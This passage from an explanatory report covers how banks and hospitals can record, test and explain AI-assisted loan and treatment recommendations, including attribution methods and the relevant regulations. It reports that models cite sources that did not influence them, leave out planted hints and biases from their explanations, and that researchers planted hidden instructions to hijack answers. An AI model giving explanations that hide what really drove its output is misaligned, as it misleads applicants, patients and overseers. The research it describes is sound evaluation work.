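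log( p / (1 − p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each weight w estimates how much its passage contributed, and the passages with the largest weights go to the top of the list. The fitting procedure favours weights of zero, on the assumption that only a few passages matter. This lets the method work with few runs. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that cause a statement from those that support it. If the model has misread a document, a search for supporting text might find nothing, but their method should point to that document. They also planted hidden instructions in the context to hijack the answer, and the method ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases. Like a planted instruction, one passage in an outdated manual can redirect the whole answer.

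When the method scores a statement, it keeps the text the model generated earlier, including the reasoning trace. If the trace already contains "above the 43% limit", the model can take the limit from there, so removing the manual may barely change the probability of the word "deny". The reviewer should score the sentence where the limit first appears, or let the model generate a new trace for each selection of passages.

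The bank may not be able to use the method with a hosted model. The method needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, and *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that models available only through a provider's interface typically don't offer these probabilities in full. The bank could count denials over repeated runs instead, but even 64 selections with 20 runs each would take 1,280 runs.

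Newer methods try to use fewer runs or give firmer guarantees. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that simple fitted equations come with no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact. They estimate the effect of removing each part of the prompt by itself. Doing this directly takes one run per part, but the number of runs their method needs depends on the accuracy required and doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. An error of about ε requires on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε runs. The guarantee holds only if the effects of complicated interactions between parts shrink quickly enough, a condition they call stability. They tested the method on a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The method also uses the model's internal calculations, so the bank would need the weights.

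### When the same rule appears twice

Suppose the old manual states the 43% limit on page 12 and repeats it in a summary table, and both passages were in the prompt. The tester removes page 12 and the denial rate stays at 82%, because the model can still read the limit in the table. The tester restores page 12, removes the table and gets 82% again. Each test suggests that the passage removed had no effect, but when the tester removes both, the rate falls to 50%.

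In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with long documents such as financial reports. About a fifth of the questions in one of their samples relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the correct source. For questions that four models had answered correctly, they then hid the marked location but left a copy elsewhere. In 41 to 56% of these cases, the model still answered correctly, but failed once they hid every copy they had identified. They tested only 25 to 32 questions per model and deliberately chose documents with copies. The percentages show how badly the single-passage test can fail when copies exist, but are weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

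ContextCite has a milder form of the same weakness. When Yuan and colleagues ran it on documents with copies, it gave the marked passage about a third of the score that a passage without copies would get, because it divided the credit among the passage and its copies. A manual that repeated its limit five times could rank lower for that reason alone.

A reviewer could also misread the result by applying a rule described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). The rule attributes an answer to the model's training when the answer stays at least as likely whichever single passage is removed. Because the prompt contains two copies of the limit, the reviewer could conclude that the model learned the 43% figure in training and leave the old manual in the index.

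One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which is a passage's average effect over every order in which the passages could be added to the prompt. In the example, whichever copy comes first raises the denial rate by 32 points and the second adds nothing, so each copy gets a value of 16 points. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds that removing one passage at a time is less accurate than this approach but reasonable when computing power is limited. The number of possible orders grows so fast with the number of passages that a tester can only sample them.

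A single disputed decision is easier to test by finding every copy and changing them all together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by having a model look for passages that state the same fact. Hiding everything the model found had 78% of the effect of hiding all the copies the researchers had marked, although across whole documents the model located only about half of the pages with copies. Searching for the figure alone finds more, but a number such as "41%" often means something unrelated elsewhere. A reviewer at the bank could search the stored prompt for "43%", "43 per cent" and "forty-three", then read each match.

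Changing every copy of the limit shows whether the recommendation depends on it. It doesn't show which copy the model used, and if each copy is enough to produce the recommendation, removing different combinations of copies can't show that either. The applicant doesn't need to know, and the bank has to remove every copy from its index anyway.

### Whether a cited passage influenced the answer

Many systems ask the model to cite a source for each statement, but this doesn't make attribution unnecessary, because a model can cite a document that didn't influence what it wrote. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document was also in the prompt and influenced the statement. A model that already knows from its training that Berlin is the capital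 of Germany can write the answer first and then attach a document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations.

In the loan case, a citation of the bank statement for "three overdrafts" would be correct even if the overdrafts had not affected the recommendation.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with smaller models. They had a model answer a question using five passages and cite a passage for each sentence. Then they copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

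The citation moved to the altered passage in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did about as badly as the model they came from, or slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. This goes further than their test, which shows that four matching words can attract a citation, but not that the original citation was wrong about its source.

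The bank's unchanged replays also correct a weakness in the earlier method by showing what happens without any alteration. One version of the earlier test used only passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, so the citation rate without any alteration was 100%. The model cited the altered passage in 79 to 90% of cases, which means the alteration lowered the rate. Without the 100% baseline, those figures could be mistaken for overwhelming evidence that the alteration caused the citations.

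The bank can test whether a cited passage affected the recommendation by removing or replacing the passage, along with any copies, and replaying the decision. If the denial rate stays the same, the citation may still help a reader verify the statement, but the bank shouldn't present it as the cause of the recommendation.

### What access to the model's internals adds

Replays test only what goes into the model and what comes out. Researchers who have the weights can also change an intermediate step in its computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity inside the model that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of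 "Austin". This confirmed a prediction that could have failed, namely that changing the state represented inside the model would change the capital it named.

In the loan case, a similar test could look for activity that represents "over the limit", suppress it and see whether the recommendation changes. This would help distinguish a model that compared the ratio with the limit from one that reacted to something else in the old manual. The test would still only describe how the model works when it is re-run, and each prompt takes a lot of expert work. Lindsey and colleagues also had to train a more readable substitute model to find such activity.

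Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, are meant to produce explanations that are much easier to read. One copy of the model turns a piece of internal activity into a short English description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the original activity from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In one successful use, when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated English speakers as Russian, the descriptions helped the developers trace the fault to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

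Šekrst and Geld, writing in October 2026, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activity, not that it is right about what the activity does. Suppose a description in the loan case reads "debt ratio above a threshold; the model is deciding to deny". The second copy may be able to rebuild the activity from the first half alone. The second half could be false and the score might hardly change, but a loan officer would naturally read it as the reason for the denial.

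The developers treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. In one case they edited a description so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse" and converted the edited description back into internal activity. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. The critique is therefore strongest against people who read the descriptions without doing such tests. A bank that receives a description from its provider should ask what happened when someone changed the activity it describes.

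Few banks will use these methods. They require the model's weights and internal activity, which providers of hosted models normally don't give customers. A bank with an open-weight model has access to both, and it can recreate the activity by running the stored prompt and output through the model again, so it doesn't have to store huge files for every decision. But it would also need specialists to train the extra models and test their results. Each natural language autoencoder that Anthropic built covers just one layer of one model, so the specialists would have to start again when the bank switched to a new model.

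## Explaining a credit denial

In the United States, a bank that refuses a loan must usually notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The bank in the loan case would probably have to give its reasons before anyone complained, noticed the old manual or reran the model.

### The reasons a US lender must give

A lender's duty to explain a credit denial comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under section 1002.9, the lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. An applicant who is told they can ask has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to answer, which gives it more time to run tests.

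The lender must disclose its principal reasons for denying credit, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets no fixed number of them in its official commentary. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's credit score was too low. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice could therefore give "debt-to-income ratio" as a reason without mentioning any limit.

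The duty can also arise before the applicant fills in a form. In an example from the CFPB, a lender that tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy has denied an application. If a bank's chatbot evaluates a customer's finances and tells them they would be refused, the bank has probably also denied an application and would need a record of the conversation.

The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is complex. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when the real reason was different. A passage reproduced by Compliance Alliance calls for an accurate description of the factors "actually considered or scored". Circulars are guidance, which the CFPB can withdraw without changing the regulation, so a bank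 should check that they are still in force before citing them. The accuracy requirement also appears in the official commentary, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

Regulation B still requires creditors to give reasons and keep records after the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended on that date, has sections on both duties. CustomsMobile's copy of *Appendix C to Part 1002*, checked in August, still contains the sample denial notices.

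### Whether the prompt is "used in evaluating" an application

Section 1002.12 requires lenders to keep certain records for 25 months after they notify a consumer of the decision. These include the application and, in the CFPB's published text, "any other written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". The regulation doesn't mention prompts, retrieved passages or reasoning traces, so the bank has to work out whether this phrase covers them.

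The case for keeping the prompt is strong. When a computer makes the decision using only items that the lender entered from a written application, the commentary lets the lender keep those items instead of the whole application. For a language model, the closest equivalent is the prompt, because it is the information the bank entered. A bank that never saved the prompt might argue that it had no recorded information to keep. But its software wrote the text and sent it to the provider, and a court may not want to reward a lender for discarding it.

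The retrieved passages are harder to classify. The regulation exempts information that the lender has returned at the applicant's request, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of the applicant's own papers, such as payslips. A bank that kept paper files would not have put a copy of its lending manual in each one. But the phrase "any other" information is broad, and the model used the page with the 43% limit as an input, so the plain wording favours keeping that page.

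A reasoning trace is a product of the evaluation, so the bank could argue that it isn't information used in the evaluation. That argument is strongest when the reasoning is encrypted and nobody at the bank can read it, and weaker if the loan officer read the trace before confirming the denial. The model's recommendation is more clearly information used in the evaluation, since the officer relied on it.

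It is safer for the bank to treat the whole decision record as covered by the 25-month retention rule. If it kept only the application, the bank statement and the final recommendation, it could argue that it had complied, but it would have no way to check whether "debt-to-income ratio" was an accurate reason for the denial.

### What bank examiners may ask for

Until April 2026, examiners assessed banks' models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving"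 (quoted in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not the bank's loan assistant.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for examiners on "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework ranks uses in four illustrative tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the second. The ranking depends partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for a denial notice.

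The bank would probably place its loan assistant in the second tier because an officer confirms each recommendation. But PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't accept a click on "approve" alone as oversight. An examiner who found that officers confirmed denials within four seconds might disagree with the bank's ranking.

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists "records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" among the things banks should consider. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that a bank may need records of approvals, interventions and system activity to show that its oversight worked. Nobody could reconstruct the loan recommendation without the prompt, so the OCC framework comes closer than Regulation B to requiring a full decision record.

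However, the framework isn't binding. The OCC says it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring, departing from it does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank must address. An examiner could still object to an inaccurate denial notice under Regulation B, and a bank that hadn't kept the prompt would struggle to defend the notice.

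Examiners may also find the bank's pre-launch tests insufficient. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's view that a single validation may not be enough when outputs vary or when prompts and models change. For example, the loan assistant could have passed every test before someone left the old manual in its index.

### The EU Consumer Credit Directive

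European lenders have had a more specific duty since 20 November 2026, when EU countries had to start applying Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18 entitles the applicant to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

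Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender can't avoid these duties by showing that an officer confirmed the recommendation. A lender that rejects an application must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing, that they can have a person assess the case, and how to contest the decision.

Lenders must document their assessment procedures and keep the information about the applicant's finances that they relied on. Neither record would show which limit the model had received, so the bank would still need the prompt.

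### What the bank knows about the loan case

Suppose the bank has kept the full record and run the replays. The table separates what the bank can prove from what the tests only make more likely.

| | The record proves | The replays support | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old manual | The prompt contained a 43% limit, the limit in force was 45%, and the applicant's ratio was 44% | The old manual raised the denial rate by about 34 percentage points | Whether it made the difference in the original run; the chance is between 41% and 63%, before sampling error |
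| Overdrafts | The bank statement in the prompt showed three | With the old manual in the prompt, they raised the denial rate by 17 points | Whether the original run would have ended in denial without them |
| Loan officer | The officer confirmed the denial, and the log shows what was on screen and for how long | Nothing, because the replays test only the model | Whether the officer would have confirmed an approval |

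A bank would usually turn this into a notice by picking a reason from the sample form, which includes "excessive obligations in relation to income". Its lawyers could reasonably defend that reason, because the model did consider the ratio and a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted.

The notice would still mislead the applicant, who would naturally conclude that their debts were above the bank's limit. They might cut their monthly payments by $42, which would bring the ratio down to 43%, although they had already met the real limit. The notice also wouldn't give either figure, so the applicant couldn't discover the mistake by comparing the notice with the bank's published policy.

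Citing the overdrafts instead would be no better, because the bank can't show that they caused the denial, and nobody has yet decided whether they justify a denial under the current manual. The bank should reconsider the application rather than reword its explanation, because it should not have made the decision in that way.

A loan officer who took no part in the first decision should reconsider the application using the current manual and the original documents. The officer should not see a new recommendation from the model, because it denied this application in 48% of replays even with the right policy. If the current manual doesn't treat three overdrafts as grounds for denial, and the officer finds no other problem, the bank should approve the loan.

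The first letter might read:

> We have withdrawn our decision to refuse your application for a loan of $18,000. An AI system helped us assess your application, and we gave it an outdated version of our lending policy. That version set a debt-to-income limit of 43%, but the limit in force was 45%. Your ratio was 44%, so you met the correct limit. A loan officer who was not involved in the first decision will assess your application under our current policy. The officer will also consider the three overdrafts on your bank statement. You are welcome to contact us to explain them or to correct anything in your application. We will write to you with a new decision by the date below.

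The letter contains no claim that the old limit caused the denial and no promise of an approval. Mentioning the overdrafts gives the applicant a chance to respond before the new decision.

If the officer then refuses the loan because of the overdrafts, the bank must send a new denial notice. The notice would include the standard statement of the applicant's rights and the name of the supervising agency, and could give "three overdrafts shown on your bank statement" as the principal reason. That reason would be accurate because it describes what the officer considered in the new assessment.

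Regulation B may excuse the original notice if the mistake was an "inadvertent error", meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical one. The bank would have to show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. It would also have to correct the notice as soon as possible. Leaving an old manual in a search index might qualify, but a bank with no procedure for removing old editions would find it hard to use this defence.

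### Factors that the model's reasoning leaves out

The bank can find the old manual by reading the prompt. A reviewer is less likely to suspect that an applicant's name or a sentence about their church affected the decision, and the model's explanation may omit that detail.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such factors using 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model first read a small sample of the applications and suggested attributes that might affect a decision, such as gender or writing style. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one with it removed or reversed. The model under test decided on both versions. With b for the number of pairs in which it approved only the first version, c for those in which it approved only the second,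 and n for all pairs, the effect is:

Δ = (b − c) / n

For example, suppose a model approved 220 applicants only when the application mentioned a minority religion and 128 only when it mentioned the majority religion. The effect would be (220 − 128)/2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. If the decisions changed only by chance, the two counts would be about equal. The researchers called an attribute unmentioned if the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

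The unmentioned effects on loan approvals ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. Five of the seven models favoured women, by up to 2.8 points. Two versions of Google's Gemma favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured members of minority religions by 3.7 points, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

In one of those pairs, Claude called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. The versions differed only in a sentence about religion. A bank that took its reasons from the first trace would tell the applicant that their debts were too high. The model gave one response to each version, so chance may have caused the difference in that pair, but chance can't easily explain a consistent difference over 2,500 pairs.

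The exact figures are uncertain. About a third of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues detected across lending, hiring and university admissions have 95% intervals that include zero. A language model also generated the paired versions and may have changed more than the intended attribute, although another model screened out 42% of the proposed attributes for this kind of problem. When the researchers deliberately gave a model hidden biases, their method found 85% of them, and it can only find biases involving attributes that someone has thought to test.

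These effects are too small to find by replaying one applicant's file 200 times. If the denial rate were around 50%, the bank would need about 1,400 runs of each version to distinguish a difference of 3.7 points from chance. It should instead test many applications in pairs before using the model, and again after each change. If it finds that religion or sex affects decisions, the problem is more serious than an inaccurate notice, because a lender may not consider a prohibited basis in evaluating creditworthiness, according to the FDIC's examination manual.

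An older experiment, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, varying the applicant's stated race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant Black reduced approvals about as much as lowering the credit score by 120 points. This figure follows from the results for GPT-4 Turbo, while the introduction to the paper's 2025 version gives 52 points for the models generally.

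The instruction "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. The researchers told the model to return only a decision and a rate, so their experiment can't show whether a reasoning trace would have mentioned race. They also found disparities when they replaced race with names or cities associated with it, so deleting the "race" field from a prompt is not enough to prevent them.

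Together, the two experiments show that the direction of an effect can differ between models and that one extra sentence of instructions can change its size. A bank can't use them to predict the direction of bias in its own model, because the models tested are old and the two research groups used different prompts and applications. The bank needs to test the exact model and prompt template it uses, and keep the results with their version numbers.

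### Letting the model extract facts and a rule decide

A bank can avoid many of these problems by using the model only to fill in a form from the application and bank statement: monthly income $4,200, monthly debt payments $1,848, overdrafts 3. An ordinary program then calculates the ratio of debt payments to income and applies either the bank's rules or a fixed scoring formula.

With this design, the bank can explain exactly how the extracted facts led to the decision. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. The bank can find out whether a lower ratio would have led to approval by changing one number and running the program once. The bank can also give truthful principal reasons without a reasoning trace, because the program can record which rule the applicant failed.

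The program could still contain an outdated limit, but the 43% would be in one place, with a version number and a date, and a reviewer would find it in minutes. The bank could also search its database for every applicant with a ratio between 43% and 45%. With the original design, it would have to search thousands of prompts and then work out how the limit had affected each decision.

The remaining errors are in the extraction. The model might read take-home pay as gross income, miss a second loan or count a subscription as a debt. Near a limit, a small mistake can change the decision. If the model read the applicant's income as $4,100 instead of $4,200, the ratio would rise to 45.1% and the program would deny the loan. The denial notice would accurately describe the program's calculation, but the income used in it would be wrong.

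Errors in the extracted figures are easier to find than errors in a recommendation because the documents usually contain the right answer. The bank can make the model give the page and line for each figure, have staff compare a sample of forms with the documents, and report an error rate for each field. It can also show applicants the extracted figures before it decides, since an applicant can spot a missing $100 of income much more easily than a flaw in 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

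Some fields require judgment, such as whether irregular payments from a relative count as income, and the applicant's name could influence the model's choice without appearing in the form. A field such as "financial discipline: poor" would be worse, because it would let the model make most of the credit decision during extraction. The bank should limit the form to facts that a second reader could confirm, send doubtful items to a person, and run the same paired tests on the extracted values.

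The design also disadvantages applicants whose circumstances don't fit the rules. A language model could read a letter explaining that all three overdrafts happened in the week an employer paid wages late. A program that only counts overdrafts couldn't take the letter into account. The bank could let an officer override the program, but it would then need to record the officer's reasons as carefully as the rule the officer set aside.

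## Explaining a medical recommendation

Doctors can rarely let a model fill in a form and leave the decision to a fixed rule, as a bank can, because the choice of a test or treatment often depends on judgement about the individual patient. The table shows three ways hospitals and insurers use AI, each of which needs a different record.

| Use | Who may ask for an explanation | What they need |
|---|---|---|
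| Advising a clinician | The patient, a hospital safety reviewer, a court, a regulator | What the model received and recommended, what the clinician saw, and what the clinician decided |
| Drafting a note from a recorded visit | A patient who disputes the note, a clinician who relies on it later, a safety reviewer, a court | What people said, what the model wrote and what the clinician changed |
| Deciding whether insurance covers care | The patient, an appeals reviewer, a court, a regulator | The policy terms, the medical facts, the tool's output and who made the decision |

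A patient usually wants to know whether a mistake affected their own care. A safety reviewer also has to find out whether the same fault could harm other patients, and a court may have to decide who was responsible. A regulator is more likely to want version numbers and error rates across many patients.

### A scan that nobody ordered

Suppose a patient is losing weight for no clear reason, and a doctor is considering a CT scan with contrast dye. Three weeks earlier, when the patient was dehydrated, a blood test put their kidney function at 27 on the eGFR scale, where higher is better. This morning's test gave 61. The hospital's guideline advises against the dye when eGFR is below 30.

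The doctor asks the hospital's language model whether to order the scan. The search step returns the old result but misses the new one, so the model advises against the scan and the doctor agrees. Two months later another hospital finds a tumour, and the patient asks why nobody ordered the scan.

The medical chart contains both blood results and a note that reads "CT with contrast deferred because of kidney function". A reviewer can see from the chart that the stated reason was wrong. But the chart would look the same whether the model did not receive the new result, received it and ignored it, or recommended the scan and was overruled by a doctor who remembered the earlier result of 27. The decision record can show which of these happened.

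| Stored field | Result missing | Result retrieved but ignored | Clinician's override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results the search step returned | 27 | 27 and 61 | 27 and 61 |
| Prompt as sent | 27 | 27 and 61 | 27 and 61 |
| Raw output | Advises against the scan | Advises against the scan | Recommends the scan |
| Clinician's action | Accepts the advice | Accepts the advice | Rejects the advice and gives a reason |

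The hospital needs to know what happened because the right response depends on it. If the result was missing, engineers have to fix the search step and look for other patients whose recent results it missed. If the model ignored the result, they have to change the prompt or the model. If the doctor overruled good advice, the hospital should talk to the doctor, who may have had another reason, such as the patient's earlier reaction to the dye.

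The record should also include the time of each step and the version of the search index the model used. Suppose the laboratory releases the result at 9:10 and the doctor asks the model at 11:00, but the index updates only at night. From the chart, it would look as if the model had the result, and only the index version would show that it didn't. The times also show whether the doctor opened the recommendation before deciding, because a doctor who had already decided against the scan didn't override the model.

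To check whether the model ignored the new result of 61, the hospital can run the prompt repeatedly with and without it. If the model advises against the scan about equally often either way, the result had little effect. If including the result usually leads the model to recommend the scan, the original advice was probably due to chance.

With a full record from the first history, the hospital could tell the patient: "The software that advised your doctor used a kidney test from three weeks earlier. A newer and better result was in your chart, but the software didn't find it." The hospital would need the replays and the doctor's account to say whether the doctor would otherwise have ordered the scan.

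### Whether the clinician can check the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Under federal law, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a practice guideline. It must support the professional's judgement with recommendations. Its developer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

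The scan assistant could meet all four, since it reads blood results and guidelines and advises a doctor. It would be a device if it analysed the CT images. A version that advised patients directly would also be a device, although FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some such software.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, which inputs it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data. FDA suggests identifying guidelines by date or version, which would help a doctor notice an outdated one.

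A warning about missing data might not have helped in the scan case, because the software had a kidney result and a simple check would have found nothing missing. The doctor would have been more likely to check the chart for a newer test if the screen had shown the result's date, as in "eGFR 27, three weeks ago".

FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions meets the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check its recommendation. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows under time pressure. The 2022 guidance treated urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA moved it to the fourth without explaining which decisions count as time-critical. A hospital that uses the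 scan assistant in its clinic and its emergency department may therefore be unsure whether the exemption covers both.

The guidance isn't binding, and the fourth criterion concerns the software's design. A developer can meet it by displaying the right information and then discarding it. When the patient complains two months later, the hospital can describe what the screen normally shows but can't prove what the doctor saw that day. The hospital should store the displayed text and dates with the recommendation.

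### HIPAA and certified health records

Aptible's *HIPAA Audit Log Retention Requirements* quotes HIPAA's audit-control rule, which requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems containing or using electronic patient information. A model that reads patients' charts is part of such a system, but the rule doesn't list the fields to record. A hospital might record only who opened which chart and when. This log would help it catch an employee snooping on a neighbour, but would be the same in all three histories of the scan.

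HIPAA's six-year rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic PHI*, covers the documentation that the security rules require, such as a hospital's security policies and its written records of required actions and assessments. People sometimes mistakenly apply it to every medical record. The six years run from the date the document was created or the date it was last in effect, whichever is later. If a hospital adopts a policy on reviewing its AI logs in 2026 and replaces it in 2029, it must keep the old policy until 2035.

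*HIPAA Data Retention Requirement* (Henry, 2025) explains that the six-year rule doesn't cover the medical chart itself. *HIPAA Security Rule Audit Log Retention Period* (Henry, 2026) adds that HIPAA sets no specific period for keeping audit logs, though the logs can help show how a hospital's controls worked. A hospital that deleted the scan prompt after a month would therefore probably not break the six-year rule, but other laws or a pending lawsuit could require it to keep the prompt.

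A separate federal programme certifies health-record software. Developers whose certified software includes predictive decision-support tools, including AI tools, must give customers detailed information about those tools. Officials call these the "model card" requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A model card covers how developers built, trained and tested a tool. A hospital could learn from the card that the scan assistant had never been tested on patients with changing kidney function, but it could not learn which blood result the model received for a particular patient.

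ASTP/ONC, the office that runs the programme, has proposed removing the model card requirements completely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It argues that they have no demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The existing duties apply until a final rule replaces them, and Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers not to remove anything before then. A hospital should check the rule's status before relying on either version. It can also require the same disclosures in its contract with the developer, so that it receives them whatever the outcome.

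### Whether medical explanations mention what influenced them

A busy doctor may check a recommendation by reading the model's explanation, so researchers have run hint tests on medical questions too.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. One version of the sentence gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. The first two columns of figures below show how often each model then chose that answer. The last two show how often, in a subset of 1,153 questions, the visible response didn't mention the sentence.

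| Model | Wrong answer after invented evidence | Wrong answer after bare assertion | Evidence not mentioned | Assertion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion was more effective than the evidence and less visible afterwards. In a hospital, the closest equivalent might be a line such as "CT not indicated" in an earlier note. A model could follow that line and then write several paragraphs about kidney function to explain its recommendation.

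If a response doesn't mention the sentence, the model may have either followed it or ignored it. Among responses that didn't mention it, GPT-5.4 had followed the sentence in 61% of cases when it was an assertion, but in only 2% when it was invented evidence. A doctor doesn't know which kind of misleading text is in the chart, so they can't tell how likely it is that the model followed a sentence it didn't mention.

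The reasoning traces of the two open-weight models were far more informative, and omitted the planted sentence in at most 19% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another model look for corrupted decisions without telling it what they had planted. They set this detector to raise false alarms on 5% of clean cases. It caught 46% of the corrupted decisions from gpt-oss-120b's traces, and 78% once they had described the typical signs of corruption. From visible responses alone, it caught at most 32% of any model's corrupted decisions. The 78% is probably optimistic, because they wrote the description using the same data they tested it on. Even 46% is a strong reason for a hospital to prefer a model whose full trace it can store.

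They also examined 40 traces in which the smallest model followed the planted sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to a clean copy of the question and had the model finish the answer 30 times. When the planted sentence gave invented evidence, the model typically became 50% likely to give the wrong answer about a third of the way through the trace. When the sentence was a bare assertion, this happened nearly three quarters of the way through. They made no comparison with clean traces, so the later rise may partly reflect when models normally settle on an answer. A tester who removes a misleading sentence from the prompt should therefore remove the old trace too, even if the trace never mentions the sentence.

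Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three commercial models on 100 questions from medical licensing exams. When they added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, Claude 4.1 Opus chose that option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT-5 in 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. An automatic search for certain phrases counted the acknowledgements, so it may have missed subtle ones.

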